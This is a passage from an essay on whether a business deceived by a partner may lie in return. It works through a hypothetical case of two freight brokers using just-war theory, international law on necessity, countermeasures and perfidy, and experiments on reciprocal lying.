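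He focuses mostly on another ground, entrapment, which happens when a state uses an ally's promise of support to drag that ally into a reckless war. He argues that a state may refuse to help if it reasonably believes entrapment is imminent and highly likely, and has clearly told its ally of its concerns without success. In his hypothetical example, a new Greek government plans to provoke a Turkish attack so that France will have to join a war over Cyprus. France learns of the plan and protests, first through diplomats and then in a call from its president. If Greece goes ahead anyway, France may refuse to fight.

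Rubin argues that Greece would be exploiting France's promise and would forfeit its right to French help until it dropped the plan. He adds that if allies knew this rule in advance, they would be less likely to try entrapment. He responds to the objection that France might be mistaken by arguing that many people accept striking first against an imminent attack, which also means acting on a belief that could be false.

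That reply does not fully answer the objection. If Greece has no such plan, it has not exploited anyone or forfeited anything, however reasonable France's belief may be. France might have an excuse for staying out, but Greece would still have a claim to France's help. Alder has the same reason to be careful about treating a suspicion as proof.

Rubin's two grounds show the difference between urgency and a partner's wrongdoing. South Korea can rely on danger alone, while France relies partly on what Greece is doing. Neither country needs to deceive its ally. France tells Greece what it knows and what it will do, much as Alder would if it openly suspended the agreement.

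### How claims of urgency go wrong

People may go on claiming an emergency after it has passed. Walzer thinks Britain's emergency ended in the summer of 1942, when Churchill said that Soviet resistance and American help had opened other ways to win. Yet most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that. Under international law, an obligation revives once the necessity ends. France once removed two of its agents from a Pacific island where it had promised New Zealand it would keep them. An arbitration tribunal accepted that one of them had urgently needed medical treatment, but held that France still broke its promise by not sending him back afterwards.

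Some claimed emergencies are permanent conditions. Freight brokers always face thin margins and competitors who might undercut them. If those pressures justified lying, Alder could lie every Monday. According to the ICRC, the Red Cross body that works to uphold the laws of war, states cannot plead necessity to escape those laws unless a rule expressly allows it, because the laws are meant for emergencies. The brokers' agreement is similar on a small scale. Each firm must have known that an honest figure would sometimes lose it a load, so Alder cannot treat such an ordinary loss as an emergency.

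People may also have helped create the danger they cite. Hungary pleaded necessity for stopping work on the dams, but the court found that Hungary had helped cause the situation. If Alder is short of cash because its owner spent the reserves on a new office, it is hard to see why Birch should pay for this. Small contributions matter less, and Article 25 would not bar the plea just because Alder could have kept slightly larger reserves.

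*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether a country's enemies could make the same plea. Birch might be able to, if it was close to failing last Monday and thought a false report was its only way out. If Alder's emergency could justify lying to an honest Birch, Birch's emergency could have justified lying to an honest Alder. Alder should therefore judge Birch's lie by the standard it wants to apply to its own.

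The most common mistake is probably to overlook an honest option. Alder has several:

- **Silence.** Alder can send no figure and tell Birch that it has stopped reporting. This fails if Birch can work out the answer from the silence.
- **Refusal.** If Birch phones and asks, Alder can say that it will not discuss its trucks. It could make this less revealing by refusing every week, whatever the number is.
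- **Delay.** Alder can ask for more time, from Birch or from whoever is putting it under pressure. A figure sent after the loads have gone may do it no harm.
- **Exposure.** Alder can tell Birch what it knows and ask for compensation, or tell the customer they share. This may cost Alder the relationship, but it would probably put an end to Birch's deception.

These alternatives don't have to be as cheap or convenient as a lie. Under Article 25, a lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more. This rule may be too strict for a small lie that prevents a large loss, but Alder can hardly say it had no choice just because the alternative was awkward.

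If Alder confronted Birch, Birch would stop believing Alder's figures, so Alder cannot try confrontation first and lie only if that fails. To claim that the lie is a last resort, Alder needs good evidence in advance that confronting Birch would be useless.

### Alder's lost margin and Alder's insolvency

Suppose Alder has eight trucks free. If Birch knows this, it will cut its prices, and Alder will make $3,000 less next week. That loss would not threaten the firm or anyone's livelihood. Alder could avoid most of it by sending no figure, and could go to court or an arbitrator over the loads it has already lost. A claim of urgency therefore fails the necessity test and the first three of Kavka's conditions. A false figure might also mislead shippers who hear it from Birch.

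Now suppose Alder's bank will call in its loan on Friday. The loads that Alder turned away last Monday would have covered the payment. Alder's only hope is to win a contract that a shipper will award on Tuesday, and Birch will also bid for it. If Birch learns that Alder has eight trucks free, it will bid very low. Forty people work for Alder, and many would struggle to find other jobs.

This loss is serious and imminent, and Birch largely caused it. But the size of the loss does not show how much the lie would help. Suppose Alder has a 10% chance of surviving if it sends a true figure, 50% if it openly sends none, and 60% if it sends a false one. The lie improves Alder's chances by fifty percentage points compared with sending the true figure, but by only ten compared with openly sending none. Alder might also do better than 50% honestly, by showing the bank that Birch owes Alder money and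 asking for another week.

The lie is a last resort only if more has gone wrong. The bank has refused to wait, and no court could rule before Friday. Alder knows that Birch has no cash to pay compensation this week. If Alder stayed silent, Birch would assume that Alder was bidding and would cut its own price just as far as if it knew the true number of trucks. Reporting one truck would make Birch think that Alder could not take the contract.

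In that case Alder has a good argument for sending the false figure. Birch may lose a contract, but its own lie created the shortage, so it is fairer for Birch to bear that loss than for Alder's employees to lose their jobs. But the shipper has done nothing wrong and could pay more because Birch is no longer competing hard, so Alder should keep its bid close to what it would have offered against an ordinary competitor. If Cedar is also bidding honestly, the argument is weaker, because Alder may be saving its employees' jobs at the expense of Cedar's.

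If Birch had been honest all along, the same emergency might still justify the lie, but Alder would have more to make up for. Article 27 of the same articles leaves open whether a state that relies on necessity must compensate others for their losses, and Hungary accepted that it would owe compensation even if its plea succeeded. Alder should likewise repay an honest Birch once it could afford to. Either way, the emergency would end once the bank had its money, so it would not justify another false figure the following Monday.

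## Testing a claim of retaliation

Now suppose that no bank is pressing Alder and nobody is in danger. Alder wants to send a false figure next Monday in retaliation for the one Birch sent last Monday. It has already confirmed that Birch lied and did not just miscount, but it still has to say what its own false figure is for. It might want to stop Birch from lying again, make Birch suffer for having lied, or recover what it lost because of the lie.

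### Deterring, punishing and recovering

If Alder wants to deter Birch, last Monday's lie matters only as a sign of what Birch may do later. The false figure would have to make Birch less likely to lie again, and do so better than any honest response Alder could try.

If Alder wants to punish Birch, the false figure need not change Birch's behaviour, but Birch must deserve to lose something, and the loss should be in proportion to what it did. *Contracts and Promises* (Miettinen, 2008) cites sociological and psychological research in which people broadly agree that penalties should grow with the harm an offender causes. Alder cannot control the size of this penalty. Birch might ignore the false figure and lose nothing, or rely on it and turn away its best customer. Alder would also be deciding alone, and in secret, how much Birch should lose. Someone who thinks Birch deserves to suffer could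 still deny that Alder is entitled to impose the punishment.

Recovery is the easiest aim to check with the brokers' payoffs. Last Monday Alder got 0 instead of the 3 an honest exchange would have brought, so it lost 3. If Alder deceives an honest Birch next Monday, Alder gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2, and Birch gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. Alder would have to do this twice to make up its loss, and Birch would lose 6. If Birch paid Alder 3 instead, Alder would recover its whole loss and Birch would lose half as much.

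Miettinen quotes the *Restatement*, the summary of American contract law, which says that remedies for broken contracts have also traditionally aimed to compensate the injured party rather than force the other party to perform. It acknowledges that a party may therefore do better by breaking a contract if it would still have a net gain after paying full compensation. Birch would have no net gain, because it gained 2 from its lie and would owe 3.

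Compensation would therefore also deter Birch, as long as it expected Alder to catch at least two lies in three. If Alder caught only half, Birch would have to pay 4 for each lie caught before lying stopped being worthwhile, which is more than the harm the lie did. So the penalty needed to deter Birch may be larger than the one it deserves. Miettinen finds a related conflict in a model of partnerships. When each partner has more reason to slack off the harder the other works, penalties that grow with the harm give the least support to the most productive agreements.

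People may be wrong about which aim they have. Miettinen mentions a study in which people said they punished to deter, but their choices followed what offenders deserved. Alder could test itself by asking whether it would still want to send the false figure if it would never deal with Birch again. If so, deterrence is not its main reason.

### What it takes to deter Birch

How easily Alder can deter Birch depends on how much Birch cares about later weeks. Let *w* be the value to Birch today of a payoff of 1 next week. If Birch is perfectly patient, *w* is the probability that the brokers will deal again, and it is lower if Birch is impatient.

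Deceiving an honest Alder once gains Birch 2, so a threat deters Birch if carrying it out would cost Birch at least that much. Alder could make several threats:

- **To deceive Birch for good.** Birch could then do no better than deceive Alder in return, so it would get 1 a week instead of 3. Losing 2 every week from next week on is worth 2*w*/(1 − *w*) today, which is at least 2 if *w* is 1/2 or more.
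- **To follow tit for tat.** As calculated earlier, this deters Birch if *w* is 2/3 or more.
- **To stop exchanging figures for good.** If each firm gets 2 a week without the exchange, Birch loses 1 a week. That is worth *w*/(1 − *w*), which is at least 2 if *w* is again 2/3 or more.

With these payoffs, Alder can deter Birch just as well by threatening to walk away as by threatening to copy its lies. Threatening to deceive Birch permanently would also work on a less patient partner, but if Alder ever carried out that threat by mistake, both firms would get a payoff of only 1 a week from then on.

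Alder doesn't have to leave for good, either. If *w* is 0.9, Birch loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 from a two-week suspension, which is not quite enough to deter it. A third week raises the loss to about 2.44, which would be enough, provided both firms went back to honest reporting afterwards.

Whether the threat to leave deters Birch depends heavily on how much Birch values the exchange. If Birch could get 2.5 a week without it, even permanent withdrawal would deter Birch only if *w* were at least 0.8. Tit for tat would still deter Birch if *w* were at least 2/3.

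All of this concerns threats that Birch knows about before it decides whether to lie. Alder never made such a threat, so the most it can do now is teach Birch what will happen next time.

### Why a hidden lie is a poor sanction

An offender can learn from a penalty only by connecting it with the offence. Players in the repeated game can do this because they see each other's last move. But Alder's false figure works only while Birch believes it, and if it causes Birch a bad week, Birch will probably blame the market. Johnson (2013), in *Deceiving Others After Being Deceived*, an undergraduate psychology thesis, makes the same objection to the idea that people lie back to discourage liars, because someone who does not know about the second lie cannot learn from it.

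Alder could reveal the lie afterwards by telling Birch, "We sent you a false figure because you sent us one." Birch would then understand the penalty, and being penalized might make Birch take the message seriously. But Alder could have explained itself without lying first, and could have penalized Birch openly by suspending the exchange. The lie would also give Birch a reason to doubt Alder's later figures, even the true ones.

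Lying as a sanction is easiest to defend when Alder announces the policy in advance. Alder might say, "If we catch you lying, we may lie to you without telling you." After lying, Birch could never be sure that Alder had not found out, so it would have reason to fear false figures even if it never noticed one. This might well deter Birch. But the policy works mainly by making Alder's figures useless to a liar, and Alder could do that by sending a liar no figures. The policy would also worry an honest partner, since Alder might wrongly conclude that the partner had lied.

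Open withdrawal avoids these problems. Birch knows that it has lost the figures, why, and what it must do to get them back. Alder also protects itself whether or not Birch learns anything. Contract law expects an injured party to take reasonable steps to avoid further loss, and the passage of the *Restatement* that Miettinen quotes gives the example of stopping one's own performance.

If Birch would have been honest from now on, Alder gives up 1 a week by withdrawing. Withdrawing also does not recover the 3 that Alder lost last Monday.

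### Threats that are better not carried out

Retaliation may be worth threatening but not worth carrying out. Suppose that both brokers normally follow tit for tat and that Birch has lied once. If Alder retaliates, the two will take turns lying, just as they would after a clerical slip. If Alder lets the lie pass, both go back to honesty, which is better for Alder whenever *w* is above 2/3. But the threat of tit for tat is strong enough to deter Birch in those same cases. A shrewd Birch might notice this and doubt that Alder would ever retaliate.

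Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a moral version of this problem. A nation can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff through spies or leaks. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people.

Kavka argues that, with so many lives at stake, it is right to form the intention to retaliate, even though it would be wrong to act on it. This contradicts most people's assumption that it is wrong to intend an act one knows to be wrong. An intention usually matters because of the act it leads to, but this one also affects what the enemy does. It will very probably prevent the attack, in which case nobody carries out the retaliation.

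The nation's leaders may not be able to form the intention to retaliate, though, because a rational and morally good person who sees conclusive reasons against retaliating cannot sincerely intend to do it. He would first have to become a worse person, for example one who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka concludes that it could be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself.

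The philosopher Thomas Nagel called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, because someone who was justified would be keeping his integrity. Kavka answers that people can also lose their virtue by starting a process that makes them worse later, and that starting it is not always wrong. He recognises that a strict Kantian would still reject his argument, holding that it is always wrong to intend a wrongful act or deliberately make oneself less virtuous.

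Kavka limits the argument to threats that would prevent enormous and unjust harm. He also thinks bluffing would usually work, so real cases are probably rare. A threat to send false truck figures would not prevent harm on that scale. Even if Alder had been right to make such a threat, the argument would not permit Alder to carry it out, because the paradox arises only when carrying out the threat would be wrong.

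Alder might reply that it has a reason to retaliate that Kavka's nation lacks. After a nuclear war there may be nobody left to deter, but Birch will be deciding what to report every Monday, and it will take Alder's next warning more seriously if Alder acts now. This is a fair point, but Alder can gain the same credibility by threatening something permissible. For example, it can sincerely warn that it will suspend the exchange after another false figure, and then do so. Bluffing would be worse, since Alder would be lying about its own intentions.

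Kavka notes that a defender can make a threat more believable by giving control of it to a machine or to someone eager to punish. The brokers could use a milder version of this idea by agreeing that the exchange will stop for three weeks whenever an arbitrator finds that one of them knowingly sent a false figure.

### Lying back in experiments

Researchers have studied what people do after others treat them badly. Their experiments can help show why people want to retaliate and whether doing so has the effects Alder expects. Alder can't learn from them whether it would be right to lie in return, because a common response may still be wrong.

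In *Deception and reciprocity*, Alempaki, Dogan and Saccardo (2019) tested whether people lie to those who have treated them unfairly. They put 560 students at the University of Nottingham into pairs. One member of each pair received 10 tokens and decided how many to give to the other, who got three times that amount. The experimenter then rolled a die that only the recipient could see, and the recipient sent the giver a message about the result. If the giver guessed the number correctly, both earned 10 tokens. If the recipient lied and the giver believed the lie, the giver earned only 4.

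Lying raised some recipients' earnings from 10 to 12 and reduced others' to 9. The researchers also ran versions in which a random draw, rather than the giver, determined the first payment, and versions in which recipients could choose the unequal payoffs directly without lying. The table shows how many recipients chose the outcome that hurt the giver.

| | After receiving nothing | After receiving the most possible |
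|---|---|---|
| **Profitable lie, giver chose the payment** | 80.9% | 17.0% |
| **Profitable lie, random payment** | 69.6% | 41.3% |
| **Same payoffs as the profitable lie, no lie needed** | 93.5% | 28.3% |
| **Costly lie, giver chose the payment** | 56.3% | close to zero |
| **Costly lie, random payment** | 15.2% | close to zero |

When lying was profitable, most recipients who got nothing lied even if the giver was not to blame. The rate was about 11 percentage points higher when the giver had chosen to be unfair, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.237). Kindness had a clearer effect, as far fewer people lied to a giver who had chosen to be generous than to one whose generous gift was decided by the draw.

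Lies that cost the liar money are better evidence of a wish to punish. More than half of the recipients were willing to tell a lie that cost them 1 token and took 6 from someone who had deliberately given them nothing. Only 15.2% did so when the payment was random (p = 0.003). The lie made them poorer, so they were not recovering a loss. They also could not expect to teach the giver much, since the experiment ended there and the giver never learned what the recipient could have earned.

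People also seemed to mind lying less when it cost them money. Fewer people told a profitable lie than chose the same payoffs directly, but this gap disappeared when lying was costly. Alempaki and colleagues suggest that when a lie is profitable, it may be unclear whether the liar wants to punish or wants the money. Alder's motive may be unclear too, because it would profit from its false figure.

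The givers in this experiment had been ungenerous, but they had not lied. In *The price of deceptive behaviour*, Tyler, Feldman and Reichert (2006) studied how people respond to lies. According to Johnson, participants read information about a student, supposedly from the admissions office, and then watched a video in which he introduced himself. In some versions he lied about his past accomplishments. Each participant later talked with him for ten minutes while a hidden camera recorded the conversation.

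Participants who had seen him lie were more likely to lie to him, but the increase was significant only when his lies had made him seem much more impressive than he was. Participants who heard several exaggerations also liked and trusted him less, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. The researchers thought that the participants might have been retaliating, but they also suggested that people may unconsciously copy the behaviour of those they talk to, which would not be retaliation.

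Johnson tried to separate these explanations by testing whether people who have heard a lie also lie to strangers. In a mock job interview, 35 college students interviewed an actor posing as another participant. A second actor then told the students whether the first had lied, and interviewed them in turn. Those who had heard a lie told the second actor an average of 2.22 lies, compared with 1.82 for the others. The difference was not significant (p = .52), but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The students might also have hesitated to lie to someone who had just exposed a liar. Johnson took the result to favour reciprocity, although no one in the study had a chance to lie to the original liar.

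A much larger study, Dato, Feess and Nieken's *Lying and Reciprocity* (2018), found no sign that people lie more to liars. The researchers recruited 2,400 people online for a contest in which two players reported die rolls one after the other. Anyone who rolled a five or a six was supposed to report "high." A player who reported "high" when the other reported "low" won $1.10, and the other got $0.10. The software settled ties at random. In one version, the second player could see the first player's roll and report, and so knew whether the first player had lied.

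If everyone had been honest, about a third of the second players would have reported "high." Instead, 59.2% did so after seeing the first player lie, and 66.9% did so after a truthful "high." This implies that about 39% of the second players with a low roll lied to a known liar, and about 50% to an honest winner. The difference was not significant (p = 0.292). A laboratory version with 310 people, in which nobody could be certain that the other player had lied, also found no reciprocity.

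Depending on the comparison, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 12.5 to 17.8 percentage points in the share of "high" reports, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Still, it suggests that many people who lie to a liar would have lied anyway. A later version of the research added a contest with the same payoffs in which players could improve their chances with statements that were not lies. People did reciprocate in that contest, so competition alone does not explain why they did not reciprocate when that meant lying.

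Alder is competing too, so it should be suspicious of its own claim to be retaliating if it would have been tempted to lie to Birch for the same load even if Birch had been honest.

### Punishing openly and making peace

People who have been deceived seem willing to punish the deceiver openly. In Brandts and Charness's *Truth or Consequences* (2003), one player sent another a message about the move he intended to make, but could then make a different one. The receiver could punish or reward him afterward, and so did not need to lie in order to respond. When the sender's move hurt the receiver, the receiver was substantially more likely to punish it if the message had been deceptive.

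In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) studied people who bargained several times over how to divide money. One person proposed a division, and the other could accept or refuse it. When responders learned that a proposer had lied, they refused his offers more often than similar offers from honest proposers. Yet exposure and this visible penalty did little to change how the liars behaved afterwards. This is a problem for anyone who relies on deterrence, and a hidden penalty would be unlikely to work better.

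*Retaliation, Remedies, and Contracts* (Mittlaender and Buskens, 2019) reports an experiment at Utrecht University on how people respond to broken agreements. Each of the 160 participants acted as a buyer or a seller. In some versions, the seller promised to deliver a good for 20 points, a trade that would normally earn each of them 10. The seller's costs might then rise, or someone else might offer a higher price. If the seller did not deliver, the buyer could spend 2 points to take 10 away from the seller. In one version, the buyer could also claim 10 points in damages, the full gain the buyer had expected.

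The table shows how often buyers punished sellers who did not deliver.

| | No promise | Promise | Promise with damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller gained 5 by selling elsewhere** | 31% | 58% | 12% |
| **Seller gained 15 by selling elsewhere** | 30% | 49% | 23% |
| **Seller avoided a loss of 15** | 21% | 17% | 20% |

Mittlaender and Buskens conclude that buyers punished unfair profits, not broken promises as such. Buyers did not punish a seller more for breaking a promise that would have cost the seller 15 to keep. Their conclusion may be slightly too simple, because half of the buyers punished a seller who broke a promise to avoid a loss of 5, compared with 36% when there was no promise. Perhaps people excuse a broken promise only when keeping it would have been expensive enough.

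Buyers met a new seller in every round, and sellers did not find out about any punishment until the end of that part of the experiment, so buyers had little to gain by deterring anyone. But many buyers lost interest in punishing once they received damages, even though damages did not undo the broken promise. Some of the wish to retaliate seems to come from being left with the loss.

Victims may also want peace more than people expect. Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan (1999), in *Once bitten*, questioned the common assumption that one betrayal in business must lead to escalating hostility. In their experiment, many people whose partners had defected were willing to reconcile, and those who demanded penance asked for less than the researchers had expected. Birch might therefore be able to repair the relationship by making modest amends, but only if it knows that Alder has found out.

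### Alder's reasons for lying back

Openly suspending the exchange and asking for compensation would serve each of Alder's three aims better than giving a false figure. Alder can offer to resume the exchange once Birch has paid, and warn that another false figure from Birch will lead to a longer suspension.

The case for lying becomes stronger if Birch refuses to pay and no court or arbitrator will make it pay. But Alder would still be taking new business from Birch, and might take too much, whereas someone who takes back a stolen bicycle recovers the same thing he lost. If Alder already owes Birch for another job, it could openly deduct its loss from that bill and let Birch dispute the amount. Otherwise it may have to bear the loss or try to win the business back by competing harder.

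## Choosing among stratagems, lies and broken pledges

Alder could have a good reason to act against Birch and still choose the wrong way to do it. Writers on war have compared stratagems, lies and broken pledges for more than two thousand years, because enemies try to deceive each other but also have to arrange truces, exchange prisoners and eventually stop fighting. Most allow a commander to mislead the enemy in many ways, but not by breaking a promise to him.

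### Oaths to pirates and to Carthage

The Roman statesman Cicero tells the story of Marcus Atilius Regulus in *On Duties* (44 BC). The Carthaginians captured Regulus, a Roman general, and sent him to Rome to seek the release of some noble prisoners. He had sworn to return if the Romans refused. Regulus advised the Senate to refuse, because the prisoners were capable young officers and he was old. He then went back to Carthage, knowing that his captors would torture him.

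Some people thought Regulus was foolish to keep his oath. They quoted a tragedy in which King Atreus, accused of breaking faith, answers that he never gives his word to the faithless. Cicero thinks the line suits a wicked king, but suspects that anyone who adopts it as a principle wants "a mere loophole for perjury".

He condemns tricks just as strongly. After the battle of Cannae, Hannibal let ten Roman captives go to Rome on their oath to return if they could not arrange an exchange of prisoners. One of them left the camp, went back to it a little later as if he had forgotten something, and then went to Rome and stayed there, claiming that he had already returned. The Senate sent him back to Hannibal in chains.

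Yet Cicero says that someone who promises pirates a ransom for his life may keep the money, even if he swore to pay. Tarwacka, a scholar of Roman law, explains that only foreign countries and organised societies counted as lawful enemies. Pirates were the enemies of all mankind, and pledges and oaths made to them were not binding. The exception therefore depends on the pirates' status and applies even if they have kept their word.

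The man in Cicero's example has another possible excuse, which is that the pirates were threatening to kill him when he promised to pay. In *On Good Faith Between Enemies*, Grotius (1625) considers this threat separately from the pirates' crimes. He thinks that pirates, as human beings, have a right to what people promise them. Criminals can forfeit their property and even their lives, but Grotius argues that anyone who makes a bargain with a known pirate has agreed to overlook his crimes for that purpose. He does release people who promised out of unjust fear, unless they swore an oath, which also binds them to God. But someone who comes freely to ransom a captive friend has to pay.

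Neither excuse helps Alder. Birch is a lawful firm that answers to the same courts as Alder, which makes it more like Carthage than a pirate ship, and nobody forced Alder into the agreement.

### What Grotius allowed against an enemy

Grotius accepts most feints. In *What is Lawful in War*, he describes how Romans under siege in the Capitol threw loaves of bread into the enemy camp to hide their hunger. He also defends Joshua, who ordered his men to pretend to flee at the city of Ai. The enemy took this as a sign of fear, but Joshua had never agreed with them about what running would mean, so he was free to march in any direction, at any speed, looking as frightened or as brave as he liked.

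Grotius is more hesitant about false statements, because people who use words have tacitly agreed to give them their common meaning. He reports that Plato, Xenophon and other respected writers allowed false statements against public enemies, but says that this goes further than he has gone himself.

Even this wider permission covers only statements of fact. According to Grotius, war can change the reasons for the duty to speak the truth, but a promise gives the other person a new right, which war does not remove. This includes unspoken promises. An army that asks for a parley, for instance, is promising that the enemy's envoys will be safe there.

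Grotius holds that people owe good faith even to a treacherous enemy, but he describes two cases in which someone can withhold what he promised without treachery. In the first, the other side has broken its part of the same agreement. In the second, the other side owes him something of equal value, perhaps because of a different agreement or an injury. He can then keep what he promised and set it against the debt, taking care not to harm third parties. These rules could let Alder withhold its figures or hold back money it owes Birch, but not send a false figure.

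### Why a false truce is worse than a feint

The Swiss jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui drew much the same line in the eighteenth century. In *General rules to know what is allowable in war*, he says that a commander may deceive the enemy with false news but must never violate an engagement with him. His reason, given in *Of compacts made with an enemy*, is that the only ways to obtain peace are to destroy the enemy or to make an agreement with him. If agreements with enemies did not bind, nations could end a war safely only by destroying each other.

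The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf doubted whether agreements with an enemy are binding when they leave the war going, as a truce does. Burlamaqui answers that people negotiating a peace are still enemies, and that only a kind of truce protects them while they talk. An enemy who cannot rely on a truce therefore cannot rely on peace talks either. Burlamaqui concludes that either all agreements with an enemy are binding or none are.

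That conclusion is too strong. Enemies who distrust each other can exchange hostages, ask a neutral country to hold a disputed town, or withdraw in small steps that each side can check. Still, they have to agree on where to hand over the hostages and when to take the first step. Peace may be possible without any trust, but it will probably take longer, with more lives lost.

Emer de Vattel (1758), in *Of War*, uses two examples to distinguish lawful stratagems from perfidy. In the first, William III of England discovered that one of his secretaries was spying for the French. Hoping to surprise the French at Steenkerque, William made the man write to their commander that the allied army would be gathering forage the next day. Vattel counts this as a lawful stratagem, although it involved a plain lie. In the second, an English frigate reportedly signalled distress off Calais, then seized a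 boat and the sailors who came to help. Vattel calls this perfidy, because a ship that asks for help promises safety to those who bring it. If other ships copied the trick, sailors would stop answering distress signals, and people would drown.

Vattel thinks a commander should prefer a feint to a bloody siege when either would take the town. But he says people must tell an enemy the truth when they have expressly or tacitly promised to, or when ordinary humanity demands it and the war does not prevent it. He says it would be infamous to send released prisoners home by a dangerous road, or to deceive an enemy general who asks after his child.

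The sixth preliminary article of Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) forbids a state at war from committing acts that would make trust impossible in a later peace. Kant's examples are using assassins or poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender, and inciting treason. He argues that enemies must keep some confidence in each other's character, or they could not make peace and the war would become one of extermination. He says the article holds regardless of circumstances, so an enemy's earlier breach would not suspend it.

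Kant is stricter than the others about false news. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez (2025), in *Kant’s Spies*, quote a passage from his *Metaphysics of Morals* that forbids a state to use its subjects to spread false reports, so he would probably have condemned William's letter. They argue that he opposed spying mainly because it destroys trust between nations, not just because it is dishonest. They also think he overlooked the possibility that spying can build trust. For example, a state that secretly confirms that its neighbour is keeping a treaty has less reason to fear an attack.

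Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez also discuss Kant's principle of publicity, under which a plan is wrong if it could succeed only if kept secret and everyone would oppose it if it became known. This may help explain the line between feints and false truces, but the principle has to be applied to general practices rather than particular acts. Announcing a particular feint would ruin it, but an army can admit that it uses feints and they will still work, because the enemy cannot tell which movements are genuine. If it admitted that it used false truces, its enemies would stop respecting its white flag.

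### Ruses and perfidy in modern law

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, makes a similar distinction. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by it, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Article 37 permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, mock operations, misinformation and decoys like inflatable tanks placed in a field to draw enemy fire.

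The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A soldier commits perfidy when he leads an enemy to believe that the law of war entitles the enemy to protection, or obliges the enemy to give it, intending to betray that belief. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a soldier who pretends to be wounded and then kills someone who comes to help.

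So the law permits some lies and forbids some deception that involves no spoken lie. A false radio message about the size of an army is a lawful ruse, while the soldier with the fake wound may commit perfidy without saying a word. According to *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses*, the prohibition is meant to stop people from eroding the law by abusing its protections. If soldiers learn that an enemy who looks wounded may shoot them, they will be slower to help the next one, who may really be wounded.

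Lawyers disagree about exactly what the rule prohibits. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, quotes a United States military manual which suggests that inviting this kind of trust to capture someone may not be prohibited, although Article 37 mentions capture. Grotius allowed soldiers to wear the enemy's uniform, but Article 39 of the Protocol now forbids this during attacks. In 1947 an American military court acquitted Otto Skorzeny, a German officer whose men had gone behind American lines in American uniforms. The Case Matrix Network, which provides legal materials on war crimes, cites a commentator who thinks the acquittal is a poor guide to the law.

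### Reprisals and countermeasures

International law sometimes lets one side answer a violation with an act that would otherwise be unlawful. In war, such an act is called a reprisal. In its study of customary law, the ICRC sets strict conditions for one:

- The enemy must already have committed a serious violation, and the reprisal must aim to make it stop. Revenge is not enough.
- The state must have warned the enemy and have no other lawful way to make it comply.
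- The reprisal must be in proportion to the violation.
- The decision must come from the highest level of government.
- The reprisal must end as soon as the enemy complies.

Even then, some targets remain forbidden, including prisoners and the wounded. States disagree about civilians. Protocol I forbids reprisals against them, but when Britain joined the Protocol in 1998, it reserved a right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians with measures the Protocol would otherwise forbid.

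The peacetime equivalent is a countermeasure, governed by Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. A state may temporarily stop performing an obligation towards another state that has wronged it, to make that state comply or pay for the damage.

| | Reprisal in war | Countermeasure in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | A serious violation of the laws of war | A breach of any international obligation owed to the injured state |
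| **First steps** | Warn the enemy and try other lawful means. | Ask the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate. Urgent measures to preserve rights need not wait for notice and negotiation. |
| **Force** | Permitted against some targets | Forbidden |
| **End** | When the enemy complies | When the other state complies. The measure must usually stop earlier if the breach has ceased and a court is hearing the dispute. |

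A countermeasure should also, as far as possible, let the state resume the obligation later, and it must be proportionate to the injury. In the Danube dams case, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was disproportionate because it took control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share. A state that wrongly believes it has suffered a breach may be held responsible for its countermeasure.

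These rules suit the brokers better than the rules on reprisals, because the brokers are not at war. If Alder tells Birch that it will stop sending figures until Birch pays for the lost loads, it does roughly what Articles 49 to 54 require. Secretly sending a false figure would break the rules on notice and negotiation.

### Answering perfidy with perfidy

Vattel says that nobody may use perfidy because the enemy broke its word earlier. An enemy that breaks an agreement releases the other side from it. The victim may also suspend its promise under an unconnected agreement until the enemy makes amends. Grotius's *On Faith During the Continuance of War* similarly allows one side to resume fighting after the other breaks a truce. But resuming a war is different from offering a second truce and using it to set an ambush.

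Vattel's example of a suspended promise is harder to defend. When the French surrendered Namur in 1695, William III arrested their commander, Marshal Boufflers, despite the surrender terms. William wanted France to make amends for breaking the terms on which two other towns had surrendered. This was better than a trick, because William acted openly and France could secure the marshal's release. But Boufflers had already given up the fortress in reliance on William's promise and could hardly take it back. If Birch had already paid Alder for the use of two trucks, Alder would be doing something similar by keeping both the money and the trucks.

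Vattel also allows a deception that closely resembles answering treachery with treachery. If the enemy tries to bribe an officer to betray his side, the officer may pretend to agree and lead the enemy into a trap. During the Duke of Parma's siege of Bergen-op-Zoom, two Spanish prisoners tried to persuade a tavern-keeper and an English soldier to betray a fort. The tavern-keeper and the soldier told the governor, who ordered them to play along, and the Spanish lost nearly three thousand men. Vattel calls such a trap "just vengeance", but says that an officer who makes the first offer commits treachery himself.

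Vattel clearly cares who started it. But he also relies on the idea that a promise to commit a crime is void and that nobody should keep one. He says it would be good if traitors' promises were always unreliable. Nobody would say this about a broker's promise to report its trucks truthfully, so the exception does not apply to Alder.

It is hard to see how a perfidious attack on enemy soldiers could meet all the conditions for a lawful reprisal, though Protocol I arguably leaves room for one. The Protocol expressly forbids reprisals against the wounded and civilians, among others, but Article 37, which bans perfidy, contains no such prohibition. A state must give warning before a reprisal, and an enemy warned to expect false surrenders may start shooting at people who really want to surrender. Faking wounds would similarly endanger the wounded, whom the law protects from reprisals.

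### Applying the rules to freight brokers

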